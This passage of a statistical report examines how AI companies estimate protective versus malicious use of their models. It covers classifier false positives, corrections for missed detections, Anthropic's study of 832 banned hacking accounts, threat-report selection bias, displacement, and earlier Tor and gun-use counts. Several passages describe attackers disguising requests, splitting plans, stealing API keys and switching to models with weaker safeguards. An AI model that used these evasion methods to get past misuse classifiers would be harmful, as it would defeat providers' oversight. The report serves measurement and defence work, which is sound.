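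### Two classifiers and one log

Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, Detoxify, on the same WildChat messages. It flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05%. Both tools flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%, so only about a third of the messages flagged by either tool were flagged by both.

When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic rather than false alarms, so each classifier was missing a large share of what the other found. If every flag were correct and the tools missed messages independently, the true share of toxic messages would be about 13%, more than either tool reported. Real classifiers tend to miss the same difficult cases, which would make the true share higher, while false alarms would make it lower.

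Toxicity is also easier to judge than intent because it is mostly a property of the text itself. If two classifiers for malicious intent disagreed to the same degree, a company that counted only conversations flagged by both would report a usage ratio 2.8 times as high as one that counted conversations flagged by either.

### When both kinds of use are rare

Suppose a log of a million conversations contains 3,000 protective and 1,000 malicious ones, so the true ratio is 3. The provider runs one classifier for each kind of use. Both would count as good classifiers, since each flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations (its false-positive rate).

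The classifier for protective use correctly flags 2,700 conversations and wrongly flags 4,985. The classifier for malicious use correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 4,995. The provider therefore reports 7,685 protective and 5,895 malicious conversations, a ratio of about 1.3. The false alarms add nearly the same number to both sides, which moves any ratio towards 1. If the two false-positive rates differ, the reported ratio can be higher or lower than the true one.

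| False-positive rate, protective | False-positive rate, malicious | Reported protective | Reported malicious | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,700 | 900 | 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 7,685 | 5,895 | 1.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 7,685 | 1,899 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3,697 | 5,895 | 0.6 |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% is too high for something this rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the same result for harmful posts online, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false if 0.1% of posts break the rules.

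Kim and colleagues' study shows how easily a test can hide this problem. They checked their classifier on 500 prompts selected with security keywords, of which 74 really concerned security or privacy. Their reported accuracy figures imply just one false alarm among the other 426, but the same rate across 1.7 million prompts would produce about 4,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of everything the classifier selected. The real number is probably much lower, because a prompt that contains a word like "password" is harder to reject than an ordinary one. Unlike a company that publishes a ratio straight from its classifiers, the researchers also read the 450 sampled prompts themselves, and they set aside only 14 as incomprehensible or as containing no request.

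Statisticians have a standard correction for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It can be written as

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the reported malicious share is 0.5895%. Subtracting 0.5% leaves 0.0895%, and dividing by 0.895 gives 0.1%, or 1,000 conversations. The same steps recover the 3,000 protective conversations and the true ratio of 3.

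This correction works only if the provider knows its error rates very precisely. If it believed both false-positive rates were 0.4%, the corrected ratio would be 1.9. If it believed they were 0.6%, the corrected number of malicious conversations would be negative. To measure a rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to read about 76,000 ordinary conversations, and the corrected ratio could still be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.5.

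The correction has other limits too:

- *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the classifier discriminates poorly. If a classifier catches only 20% of malicious conversations because their authors disguise them, any error in the reported share grows about fivefold.
- It needs something to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an automatic judge flagged nothing at all in one dataset, and no formula could then recover the true rate. A provider that detects almost no malicious use can't conclude that there is almost none.
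- Error rates have to come from the same kind of conversation. Malicious users change their wording when a provider starts to catch them, so a sensitivity measured last year, or on artificial examples, may no longer hold.
- Uncertainty remains after the correction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied it to a comparison of two conditions in a chatbot test, and the corrected difference ranged from −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to show which condition scored higher.

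Removing false alarms takes much less work if staff read only the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 random conversations from each flagged set in the example, they would find about 350 that were really protective and about 150 that were really malicious, which is enough to put the ratio between about 2.5 and 3.6. This method can't find conversations that the classifiers missed, so it works only if the classifiers missed the same share of each kind. Readers must also be able to tell what a user intended, and for dual-use requests they often can't.

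### Judging the request instead of the person

Linder and colleagues propose avoiding guesses about intent by judging a request on its technical content alone. They use five dimensions: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Security experts rated example requests while ignoring any stated purpose. The scheme is meant for deciding what a model should refuse, but a provider could also use it to label a log.

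The main advantage of a content label is that a cover story can't change it. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same action with different introductions, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. Both requests would get the same content label. The dimensions also give some information about the harm a request could cause or prevent, which a simple count ignores.

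But a content label doesn't show whether a request came from an attacker or a defender. Dividing a thousand requests for code scans into protective and malicious uses requires knowing what fraction of the people who request them are attackers, which is what the count was supposed to measure. Linder and colleagues suggest adding a dimension for how often malicious users make each request, but they have no data for it. They think the ratio between malicious and legitimate frequency may matter more than legitimate frequency alone. They say even the existing ratings of legitimate frequency are highly subjective, because experts draw on their own careers. The scheme is also applied to one request at a time, so it can miss an attacker who splits a plan into harmless-looking parts.

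Anthropic already sorts requests in roughly this way. In a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes classifiers that separate computer-security requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. A provider might be tempted to divide the benign total by the prohibited total and call the result a usage ratio, but there are good reasons not to:

- Defenders regularly do some of the things on the prohibited list, such as testing whether an attack can slip past security software. Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers more.
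- What separates legitimate from harmful use in the high-risk category, according to Anthropic, is who is doing the work and with what authority. The text of a request doesn't settle either.
- A search for software flaws is high-risk if it finds flaws that other widely available models can't, and low-risk if they can. The same request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model.
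- The classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests, as a safety margin.
- Fraud and scams are outside their scope, so these categories can't be used to check OpenAI's estimate.

### Labels from verified identity

If what matters most is who is asking, a provider can verify users' identities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security professionals models that refuse less once they prove their identity. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes it harder for someone else to use a verified account.

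Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*. As updated in October 2026, it has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can join it with a government photo ID. The middle tier is for organisations that attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The highest is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every tier bans some uses, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline.

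Verification identifies a large set of users who are probably defenders, which text alone can't do. Its best use would be to measure classifier errors. A provider could run its classifier for malicious use on verified users' conversations and count the false alarms, as Campbell and colleagues did with students, but with current models and real work. The false alarm rate would be higher than for the general public, because verified professionals ask about attacks far more than most people do.

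Verification is a much weaker way to count protective use, because it covers only people who work in security. Someone checking whether a text message is a scam won't upload a passport first, and Anthropic tells developers that they don't need the programme for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws. Most protective use therefore comes from unverified accounts, and a provider can't treat unverified users as attackers. Verified users also make many requests unrelated to security, and a few may be dishonest. The programmes don't guarantee a log either. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data but exempts some organisations, and OpenAI notes that it may have less information about the user and the purpose when customers reach its models through other companies' platforms.

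No AI company appears to have published the shares of its traffic that are protective, dual-use and prohibited, although at least one has had a good opportunity to measure them. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted defenders, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the security chapter in the company's report on the model. Anthropic's classifiers sorted the defenders' requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use and ordinary dual-use, and blocked none of them. The share labelled prohibited would have shown how often vetted defenders make requests that look like an attacker's.

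## Banned accounts and threat reports: what gets detected and published

AI companies know most about the malicious users they have investigated and banned, because investigators look beyond a single conversation. But companies can ban only the users they catch, and they publish only some of those cases.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user did with Claude and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

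The researchers included a banned account only if they knew enough about its activity to match it to the catalogue, so the 832 accounts are a non-random subset of those Anthropic banned. They don't give the total number of bans. Someone who worked with Claude for weeks was probably more likely to be included than someone who asked for one piece of malware and lost access the same day, because longer use left more detail. The selection rule may also be one reason 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since an agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a chat does.

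Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. The study treats each account as one actor, although one person can hold many accounts.

### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: how threatening the user appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the observed or potential impact. A traditional risk formula instead multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero.

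The score adds its parts instead of multiplying them so that it can flag cases where one part is missing or unclear. A beginner experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce a program that can spread between computers, without wanting to attack anyone. Another user might build working malware but show no sign of having used it. A safety team would want to know about both cases, but multiplication would give both a score of zero.

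The table shows the difference, using invented accounts and a simpler score whose three parts each run from 0 to 10.

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental worm | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Working malware, no known victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Extortion with a known victim | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |

All three accounts have the same sum, but only the extortionist is known to have harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues accept this limitation. They describe their scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not as predictions of whether an attack will succeed. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 40, and the average score can't serve as the *h* in the accounting rule. The beginner, who meant no harm, wouldn't count as a malicious user.

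The score seems useful for deciding which cases to look at first. Counting techniques would be a poor substitute, since the number of techniques correlates with the score at only 0.27. The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The ranking also barely depends on how skilled the user seems. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, the new ranking of all 832 accounts correlated with the old one at 0.96. But these checks compare the score only with its own components, not with what victims lost.

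### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), more cautiously calls the evidence "consistent with" AI raising the threat that attackers pose.

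The researchers say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could explain the whole rise if the real mix of attackers stayed the same all year, but only if a riskier account's chance of entering the study grew about 2.5-fold relative to a low-risk account's. For example, Anthropic might have caught and documented 20% of both groups in the first half of the year, then 50% of the riskier group and still 20% of the low-risk group in the second. That would be a big improvement in six months, but it is possible for a company that keeps building tools to catch serious attackers. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users, so the share of riskier accounts among its bans could rise again even if attackers don't change.

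Low-risk users may also have left. If Claude refused simple requests for malware more often, or if a free model worked well enough, some of these users would have had no reason to stay. The share of riskier accounts would rise from 33.5% to 56% if about 60% of low-risk users left and everyone else behaved as before.

Better models could also have raised the scores. Anthropic released several more capable versions of Claude during the year, and the score depends partly on how much the model contributed. The same person making the same request could score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. This would be a real increase in uplift, but it wouldn't mean attackers had changed what they do. The score is also based partly on the company's safety classifiers, so a new classifier could change it without any change in use.

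There is some evidence that behaviour changed. Between the two halves of the year, use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are modest compared with the jump in risk scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both periods, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

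Better evidence that the rise is real comes from outside Anthropic's logs. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the affected organisations. It too describes attackers moving from chatbots to agents that carry out several steps of an attack. Better detection at Anthropic can't explain what Google found, so some of the rise is probably real, though how much is unclear.

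Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. This may well be true, but a sample of 832 accounts can't establish it, because its size depends on how many cases Anthropic found and documented.

### How companies choose cases for threat reports

Anthropic's broader threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake dating apps to state espionage and weapons development. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

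OpenAI also publishes case studies, which covered just over 40 networks in the roughly 20 months to October 2025, or about two a month. OpenAI's scam estimate could imply millions of messages a month from scammers alone, so these cases probably describe very little of the total misuse.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the September and November 2026 issues of its tracker as covering misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. The groups it names are examples. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) calls one of them, TeamPCP, "just one of many" using AI in similar ways. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in November Google's researchers described an automated hacking system they had found on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. Google did not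 disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

| Publication | Where the cases come from | How the company chooses them | Total for protective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Accounts banned from Claude | Enough detail to match to the catalogue | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Operations disrupted on Claude | Most notable and novel | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 and February 2026 | Networks disrupted on its models | Case studies | None (the October report has a ratio only) |
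| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September and November 2026 | Gemini, other companies' tools | Examples of new developments | None |

None of these publications gives a total for protective use, so no one can calculate the ratio of malicious to protective use from them. Adding up their malicious cases wouldn't give a useful total, because it would mainly measure how many cases the companies considered worth publishing.

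Choosing novel cases also distorts trends. Companies have less reason to write about a technique once hundreds of attackers use it, so the most common kinds of misuse can disappear from threat reports while they are still growing. In its May issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that attackers, like other people, mostly use AI for research and troubleshooting. These uses make dull case studies. The February issue is biased toward new uses, and the group describes its material there as "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept".

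Notable cases are still valuable evidence about harm. A few very damaging uses can determine *h*, the average harm per malicious use, so a company that wants to estimate it should study its worst cases closely. The company also needs the total number of malicious uses, including the unremarkable ones, to calculate the average.

### From use to publication

A malicious operation appears in a company's threat report only if its operators use the company's models and the company detects them, investigates them, bans them and decides to publish the case. The table follows 1,000 invented operations through these five stages.

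| Stage | Operations left | Examples of what drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Using any AI model | 1,000 | |
| Using this company's models | 400 | Users of competitors' or open-weight models |
| Detected | 120 | Users who disguise their purpose |
| Investigated | 60 | Cases with too little evidence |
| Banned | 50 | Ambiguous cases |
| Published | 5 | Familiar or sensitive cases |

Some operations that use the company's models appear in its log under somebody else's name. In one case in Anthropic's September report, extortionists stole a key that a victim's software used to connect to AI models, then used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. This activity would appear in the log as a legitimate customer's. Such access is also sold, and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports Google's finding that average prices for stolen AI accounts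 more than doubled during 2026.

Investigators may also find offensive and defensive use in the same account. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, after breaking into both and demanding money. Reporting a flaw is normally defensive, and a classifier given only that work would have counted it as defensive use.

Bans are a poor measure of the number of malicious users. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba used one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. A count of bans would treat this one organisation as thousands of users. Ban counts can also obscure what users were doing. Anthropic says it often removes accounts like those behind the fake dating apps through general enforcement against account abuse, so a tally of accounts banned for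 fraud might leave them out.

Protective uses don't go through most of these stages, because a company would probably count them with a classifier alone. Suppose 1,200 people use this company's models for protection and its classifier finds 1,080 of them. The platform has 400 malicious operations, so the true ratio of protective users to malicious operations is 3. But the company would report a ratio of 9 if it divided 1,080 by the 120 operations it detected, and almost 22 if it divided by the 50 it banned.

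### Correcting for missed cases

A company that knows its detection rates can correct for the cases it misses. If the rates are *r*<sub>D</sub> for protective uses and *r*<sub>M</sub> for malicious ones, the company observes *r*<sub>D</sub> × *D* protective uses and *r*<sub>M</sub> × *M* malicious ones, leaving false alarms aside. It follows that

true ratio = observed ratio × (*r*<sub>M</sub> / *r*<sub>D</sub>)

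An observed ratio of 3 can correspond to very different true ratios.

| Share of malicious use found | Share of protective use found | True ratio if the observed ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 3 |
| One third | All | 1 |
| One third | One third | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 30% | 6 |

The last row is unlikely in practice, since attackers have more reason to hide than people checking for scams do.

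The correction also means that a company looks worse when it gets better at catching attackers. Suppose a platform has 3,000 protective uses, all of which the company finds, and 1,000 malicious ones. If the company finds 20% of the malicious uses, it reports a ratio of 15. If it then doubles its detection rate to 40%, the reported ratio falls to 7.5, even though usage hasn't changed. A usage ratio would therefore make a bad performance target for a safety team, because a company could report the best ratio by not looking for malicious use at all.

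A corrected ratio still isn't enough to calculate harm, because the cases a company misses may differ from those it catches. Suppose a company finds 300 protective uses that each prevent $10 of harm and 100 malicious uses that each add $20. From these cases, AI appears to have prevented $3,000 of harm and added $2,000. If the company found only a third of malicious uses, it missed 200, and the corrected ratio of protective to malicious uses is 1. If the missed cases were the work of skilled attackers and each added $80 of harm, the total added is $18,000, far more than AI prevented. If they were clumsy attempts that each added $2, the total is $2,400, and AI has still reduced harm overall.

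Published cases could underrepresent skilled attackers, who hide better, or overrepresent them, because safety teams look hardest for the most serious misuse and may ignore thousands of feeble scams.

### When attackers go elsewhere

A ban or refusal can stop an attacker or send them to another model, which criminologists call displacement. Displacement improves the usage ratio on the platform the attacker leaves, even if the attacker does as much harm as before.

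Suppose a platform has 3,000 protective uses, each preventing $10 of harm, and 1,000 malicious ones, each adding $50. The ratio of protective to malicious uses is 3, and AI adds $20,000 of harm overall. New safeguards then drive away 600 of the malicious uses. This raises the ratio to 7.5, and the platform's log looks the same whether or not those uses continue elsewhere. If all 600 move to another model and do the same damage there, AI still adds $20,000 of harm overall. But if 300 of them stop and the other 300 do half as much damage with a worse model, the harm added falls from $50,000 to $27,500, and AI lowers harm by $2,500 overall.

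There is direct evidence of displacement. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities. They gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. These were well-funded companies, and a lone scammer may give up sooner. But attackers who already use several models can easily replace one. Mitchell reports that one China-linked group used multiple models to write attack code and deceptive emails.

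Displacement also matters when comparing models. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models among the cases in its September report. With so few malicious uses, Fable's ratio of protective to malicious uses would be enormous. Fable's safeguards would explain part of that ratio, but part would come from attackers choosing models with weaker safeguards.

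Attackers who move to an open-weight model no longer appear in the logs, and refusals may not stop them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a recent evaluation. Even if it had refused them, users could modify the model to remove its safeguards.

How much capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on computer-security tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven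 months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Anthropic's study of banned accounts ended around March or April 2026, six or seven months before Barry's estimate. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 therefore probably has a model at least as good at hacking as any that those 832 accounts could use. GLM-5.3 is clearly good enough to be dangerous, although tests don't capture everything and running a large model takes expensive hardware or a rented server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

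An older model would be good enough for many attackers. According to Matthews, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers still mostly exploit known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. A six-month lag matters more to attackers who need to find new flaws before defenders do.

Logged use can also contribute to harm that the company logging it will never see. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy hacking abilities from American models shortly before releasing its own model, GLM-5.3. If the attempt helped, requests in American companies' logs made a downloadable model more useful to attackers everywhere.

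### Estimating what nobody has found

A company can't find its detection rate by looking only at the cases it has detected. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If 30% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. Statisticians use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of hidden groups such as people who inject drugs.

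Two companies' lists of banned operations could serve as the two catches. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI misuse, so this example uses invented figures. Company A has banned 60 scam operations, company B has banned 40, and 12 are on both lists. A has therefore found 12 of B's 40, or 30%. If A found 30% of all operations, its 60 bans imply a total of 200. In general,

estimated total = (A's list × B's list) / overlap

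Together the companies know of 88 different operations, so about 112 remain undetected. This estimate is rough because the overlap is so small, and random variation alone gives a 95% range of about 120 to 265 for the total. A can also use the 30% as its detection rate. If it had reported a ratio of protective to harmful use of 3 and had found all the protective use, the corrected ratio would be 0.9.

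The method assumes that being on one list makes an operation neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Intelligence sharing breaks this assumption. Anthropic, for example, told other AI companies about the fake dating apps because the operators were using those companies' models too. Suppose A tells B about 10 operations that B had missed, and B bans them. B's list grows to 50 and the overlap to 22, so the estimated total falls from 200 to 136. The companies still know of the same 88 operations, but the estimated number they missed falls from 112 to 48.

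| Situation | A's list | B's list | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists are independent | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| A tells B about 10 operations | 60 | 50 | 22 | 136 |
| Companies recognise only half of the matches | 60 | 40 | 6 | 400 |

The last row shows the problem of missed matches, which sharing helps to solve. Companies give the same attackers different names, and an operation may use different accounts, payment cards and internet addresses on each platform. If the companies miss half of the matches, the estimate doubles.

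Differences between attackers also bias the estimate. Careless operators are easy for every company to catch, which increases the overlap between lists and makes the estimate too low. Operators who use only one company's models reduce the overlap and make it too high. Those who use only open-weight models cannot appear on either list, so the estimate leaves them out. A third company's list would let statisticians test for dependence between pairs of lists, but not for joint dependence among all three, which is likely if the companies share intelligence as a group.

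Companies should keep sharing tips even if that makes the estimate less clean, since stopping scams is more important than counting them. They could record how they found each operation and leave out of B's list any that B found only through a tip from A. This correction is imperfect because B might have found some of those operations later by itself.

A list from outside the AI companies' logs would probably work better. Google is in a good position to try this because it has both Gemini's logs and Mandiant's records of break-ins. If Mandiant had investigated 50 attacks that used Gemini, and Google had already detected 15 of them from its logs, the detection rate for that kind of attack would be about 30%. However, it is difficult to know which model an attacker used. In its May issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software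 flaw. Their code included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, and the group's researchers inferred from this style that an AI model had helped. They did not believe the model was Gemini, but did not say which one it was.

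## Earlier counts of protective and harmful use: Tor and guns

Before anyone counted scam checks on ChatGPT, researchers had tried to compare protective and harmful uses of other technologies. Criticism of two of these attempts also applies to counts of AI use. One was about Tor, a network for using the internet anonymously, and the other was about how often Americans defend themselves with guns.

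### Sorting Tor users by destination

Tor hides who is visiting a website by encrypting the traffic and passing it through several computers called relays. It also hides who runs onion services, which are sites that people can reach only through Tor. A dissident might use Tor to read a blocked newspaper, and a drug dealer might use it to run a shop.

*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) estimated how many people use Tor in protective and harmful ways. The researchers collected data over most of 2019 from entry nodes, the relays where users join the network. An entry node receives a user's internet address, which reveals the country, but not which site the user visits. The researchers therefore sorted users by type of destination, treating connections to onion services as probably harmful and connections to the ordinary web as probably harmless.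 On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of users connected to onion services. The share was higher in countries that Freedom House, which rates political rights, classes as free.

| Countries | Share using onion services | Ordinary-web users per onion user |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7% | 13.9 |
| Free | 7.8% | 11.8 |
| Partially free | 6.7% | 13.9 |
| Not free | 4.8% | 19.8 |

The last column, calculated from the shares, resembles a usage ratio but isn't strictly one, because someone who shops or reads the news through Tor may not be preventing any harm.

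In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, Jardine and colleagues concluded that these harms cluster in free countries. Lindner, in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, adds that people under repressive regimes get a disproportionate share of the benefits, mainly access to news and information with little surveillance. This is a reasonable reading of how the balance of uses varies. But the statement of significance for Jardine and colleagues' paper goes further, suggesting that the free countries that host most of Tor's infrastructure plausibly suffer a disproportionate share of the harm.

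A country can have a higher share of onion users without having more harmful users or suffering more harm. Suppose two countries of equal size each have 78 people a day using onion services. In the free country, another 922 people use Tor for the ordinary web, so the onion share is 7.8%. The other country censors the internet, so more people there use Tor for the ordinary web (1,547), and the onion share is 4.8%. Both countries have the same number of probably harmful users. Their victims may also live elsewhere, since a person in one country can buy malware and use it against people in another.

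The wording of the main result also changed, much as it did with OpenAI's estimate. The abstract gives 6.7% as the share of users, on an average "country/day", who connect to services that people disproportionately use for illicit purposes. The significance statement gives the same figure as the share of users globally who likely use Tor for malicious purposes. If each country counts equally in the average, Liechtenstein affects it as much as the United States. Lindner notes that some small, free countries, including Liechtenstein and New Zealand, have unusually high onion shares, so the share among all users could be quite different.

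### What a visit to an onion service shows

The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, had already disputed an earlier count by one of the same researchers. In 2014 Gareth Owen, who later published as Gareth Owenson, ran relays for six months and recorded how often someone looked up each onion service. He then scanned the sites to see what they contained. Those with child sexual abuse material were a small share of the total but received around 80% of the lookups.

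On the project's blog, Nick, in *Tor*, posted a reply from his colleague Roger Dingledine. Dingledine pointed out that onion services accounted for only 1.5% of Tor traffic. Even if the 80% were exactly right, it would therefore describe about 1.2% of what people did with Tor, although some readers took it to mean 80% of everything. (The 6.7% in the later study doesn't contradict the 1.5%. It counts users instead of traffic, and a person who browses the ordinary web for hours may visit an onion service for a minute.)

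Dingledine's second objection was that nearly all the sites had disappeared before Owen scanned them. Abuse sites might have attracted most of the visitors, or they might have stayed online longer than other sites. Owen's data couldn't show which was true. One commenter on the post defended the late scan as a snapshot of sites that existed at the same time, which is fair, but a snapshot can't give the share of all lookups over six months.

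The lookups may not even have come from people. Police and child protection agencies use software that repeatedly visits abuse sites to collect evidence, and another commenter, Fabio Pietrosanti, was confident that this explained the result. If so, some of the apparent demand for abuse material was really protective use. Someone else replied that police would then have to visit abuse sites much more often than drug markets, which is possible, but nobody in the discussion showed that they did. Owen himself told ITPro that "we simply don't know" what proportion of the requests came from people (*Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images*).

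A recent experiment gives a better idea of how much traffic is automated. Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi (2026), in *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots*, set up 32 fake onion sites covering eight themes in four languages. They shared neutral links through a Tor search engine and two sites for posting text. Visitors had to solve a puzzle designed to stop automated programs before they could see what a site claimed to offer. Only 7.78% of the 219,173 visits led to a solved puzzle. The two text-posting sites produced 27,072 visits but just two solved puzzles. Some people probably gave up at the puzzle, but a raw count of visits would clearly have included many automated ones.

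Some of the use that remained after removing the machines still looked harmful. Visitors solved about 2,100 puzzles for each theme. The forum that claimed to offer child sexual abuse material then drew 2,504 attempts to register or log in, compared with 699 for a forum with no clear theme and 228 for one about illegal drugs. The researchers warn that these figures count attempts rather than people, and the abuse forum had more attempts than solved puzzles. The experiment also can't show what share of onion use is harmful, because seven of the eight themes were criminal.

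The 2020 study is less vulnerable to automated visits, since a program that opens thousands of pages can still count as one user. Its main weakness is that it uses destination as a proxy for purpose. Dingledine gives examples of good uses of onion services, such as human rights activists reaching Facebook or blogging anonymously. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns that attackers use Tor to hide the source of their operations, which can target ordinary websites and networks. Lindner accepts that both groups are mixed, but says one would have to be "willfully naïve" to deny that most onion traffic goes to content that is bad for society.

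He may be right about onion services, but an error about ordinary web users would change the total number of harmful users more, because that group is about 14 times as large. Of 10,000 Tor users, 670 would use onion services and 9,330 the ordinary web. The table shows how the number of harmful users changes under different assumptions about each group.

| Onion users who are harmful | Ordinary-web users who are harmful | Harmful users | Share of all users |
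|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 670 | 6.7% |
| 80% | 0% | 536 | 5.4% |
| 80% | 2% | 723 | 7.2% |
| 80% | 10% | 1,469 | 14.7% |

Researchers can't measure either percentage from entry nodes. The comparison between countries is just as sensitive to these percentages. If 80% of onion users everywhere used Tor for harm and nobody in free countries misused it on the ordinary web, a misuse rate of only 2.5% among ordinary-web users in unfree countries would eliminate the difference between free and unfree countries. The study is therefore good evidence of where Tor users go, but much weaker evidence of how many of them do harm.

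### Two surveys of defensive gun use

Nobody keeps a log of when Americans use guns to protect themselves, and the police never hear of many cases, so researchers have relied on surveys. The best-known estimate comes from *Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995). In early 1993, interviewers dialled random telephone numbers and completed 4,977 anonymous interviews. They asked whether the respondent or anyone else in the household had used a gun for protection, even without firing it, in the past five years, and whether this had happened in the past year. Respondents reported 222 cases.

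A case counted as genuine only if it met four conditions:

- The gun user acted against a person, not an animal, and not as part of police, military or security work.
- There was actual contact with that person, so investigating a strange noise didn't count.
- The gun user could name a specific crime that seemed to be taking place.
- The gun played some part, at minimum as a spoken threat.

Kleck then read every interview that reported a defensive gun use and marked 26 as doubtful. Counting only respondents' own experiences in the past year, the two researchers estimated 2.5 million such uses a year, or 2.2 million without the doubtful cases.

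The government's National Crime Victimization Survey gives much lower figures. The National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) cites an estimate of about 116,000 defensive gun uses a year from the survey's 1992 and 1994 data, and an earlier estimate of 64,615 a year for 1987 to 1990. The telephone survey's higher estimate is more than 20 times the 116,000 figure.

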